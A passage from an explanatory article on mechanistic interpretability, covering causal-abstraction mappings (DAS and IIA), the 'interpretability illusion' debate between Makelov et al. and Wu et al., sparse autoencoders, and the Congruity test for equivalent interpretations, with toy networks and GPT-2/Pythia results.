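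The theorem shows that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear mappings on Pythia language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the one that isn't repeated.

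The mappings reached an IIA of 100% even on randomly initialized models, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear mappings were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

Some of these mappings failed on new examples. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. Even with a nonlinear mapping, one candidate algorithm stayed at an IIA of about 50% in a version of the matching-pairs task. The researchers attribute this to the mapping's limited capacity.

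One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts have nonlinear representations, and a linear mapping could miss those. If we allow more complex mappings, we have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies the complexity. Suppose a linear mapping has an IIA of 90% and a nonlinear one has 100%. The nonlinear mapping may capture a variable in the network that the linear one misses, or it may compute the variable itself. Researchers had the same debate about complex probes and never settled it.

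### Two directions that pass the same test

Linear mappings can be ambiguous too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that simply outputs its input x. It has three hidden activations:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The natural explanation is that h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ also equals x, but it is *disconnected*, meaning it has no effect on the output. h₂ would affect the output but is *dormant*, because it is zero for every input.

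Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Swapping along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both directions pass for every pair of inputs. The second swap works by using the difference in h₁ to activate h₂, a pathway the network never uses on its own. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

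They found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They used DAS to find a direction in a feed-forward layer that represented the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed little to the task. For comparison, they found another direction in the *residual stream*, the running total of earlier layers' outputs that later layers take as input.

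The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
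| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect in the feed-forward layer depended on activations that can't influence the output, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without them. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones. As with the untrained Pythia models, that effect can't reflect anything the layer had learned.

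### Is it really an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the label "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a poor test, because it rejects even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

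We can check this in the small network, where the output depends only on the part of h along (0, 2, 1). For the direction (0, 0, 1), which corresponds to h₃, that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction v gives 2.6, so the genuine direction loses more of its effect.

These figures hold only if the shortened vectors are not rescaled. Rescaling them to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, removes the loss, because the output is then 5 for both directions. Wu and colleagues incorrectly state that rescaling would make the loss larger. The test fails to single out h₃ with or without rescaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer's output depends on 768 dimensions instead of one.

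The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS found nothing, because only 4.2% of answers switched. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a large shift from one of them matters even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

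In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair may only make the model repeat one answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define the "true" explanation of a network. In the small example, the axes can be rotated so that v plays the role of h₃. They consider the illusion more likely in GPT-2 because otherwise many layers would have to contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel out. This is a judgment about plausibility that the swaps alone can't confirm.

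### Does it matter which explanation is right?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control behavior. Physicists work with both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, a developer who wants to change a network's answers may not care which of two directions they use if both work.

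This is reasonable as long as the network and its inputs stay the same. Suppose further training removes the unused copy of x from the small network, so that h = (0, 0, x). Its outputs don't change, and swapping h₃ still works. But swapping along v now has no effect, because v·h is zero for every input. A developer who relied on v to control the network could no longer do so, and ordinary tests of its behavior wouldn't reveal this.

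Joshi and colleagues recommend matching each claim to the intervention that supports it. If changing certain activations makes a model refuse a request, we can conclude that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

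The methods so far start from a concept or an algorithm that a person chose. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a list of features from the activations, and researchers name the features afterward. Paulo and Belrose (2025) and Leask et al. (2025) each reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. These results suggest that the list is not unique, so it can't serve as a standard set of candidates.

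The training objective helps explain why. It rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations from a few active features, whether or not the network uses those features. For example, suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). An autoencoder could reconstruct this perfectly from two features, each with a strength of 1, or from a single "red square" feature of length 1 with a strength of √2. A common penalty adds up the strengths, giving 2 for the separate features and about 1.41 for the combined one. The penalty therefore favors the combined feature here, even though the network stores color and shape separately.

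Intervening on the features doesn't necessarily show which concept correspondence is right, since removing either "red square" or "red" would change the network's output. Readable descriptions of features are weak evidence too. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that automatically generated descriptions can score highly even when the features come from random structure.

A variant called the *sparse shift autoencoder* learns from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under stronger assumptions, including that the pairs vary enough, it is guaranteed to recover the changing concepts up to their order and scale. But like a probe, it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

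### When do two networks have the same interpretation?

If many explanations fit a network, it may be easier to determine whether two networks work the same way than to identify the algorithm either one uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

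Their test, called *Congruity*, creates variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behavior of interest. In each of n rounds, it makes two comparisons, one starting from each network. Each comparison checks whether a network's representations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. If this happens s times, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

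With 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. If a network is closer to its own variant every time, s = 20 and the score is 0. If this happens half the time, s = 10 and the score is 1, meaning the test can't distinguish the two networks.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers: checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

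They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with names. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But models in the same family also share much of their design and training, which could make their representations similar for other reasons.

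The method can't fully avoid the earlier ambiguities. In the experiments on language models, the researchers needed a known circuit to decide which components they could change, but Méloux and colleagues found that a network can have many valid circuits. Congruity also compares representations through linear transformations, so it could miss nonlinear similarities. A high score shows that two networks share an interpretation but doesn't identify it.

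### What interventions rule out

Interventions can rule out a mapping that probing would support. In the three-activation network, a probe could read x perfectly from h₁, but swapping h₁ never changes the output. Interventions can also rule out algorithms. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, and only four had a valid mapping in their second network. Some of the other 52 might have one if a more flexible type of mapping were allowed.

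Swaps can also narrow down where a network computes something. In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues measured how well DAS could find the order of the names before and after each component. Within a single layer, IIA rose from about 11% at the input to 69% at the output, and most of the increase came from the attention component. Negative results need more caution. When a researcher disables a component, others sometimes take over its function, so the disabled component looks unimportant.

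Interventions can even separate features that always occur together in the data. Take the earlier example h = (t, k), with t for truth and k for common belief, and suppose the network's answer depends only on t. The researcher has only uncontroversial statements, so every input is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Swapping the first activation from a true statement into a false one gives (1, −1), and the answer changes. Swapping the second gives (−1, 1), and the answer stays the same. The researcher can therefore rule out the second activation as the basis for the answer without any statements on which truth and belief differ.

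A blend of the two directions would still pass, because swapping along (1/√2, 1/√2) changes both activations. The experiment also can't show that the first activation stands for truth rather than belief, since the two labels match on every statement the researcher has. To tell which it stands for, someone still needs a commonly believed statement, such as "bats are blind", and has to know that it is false.
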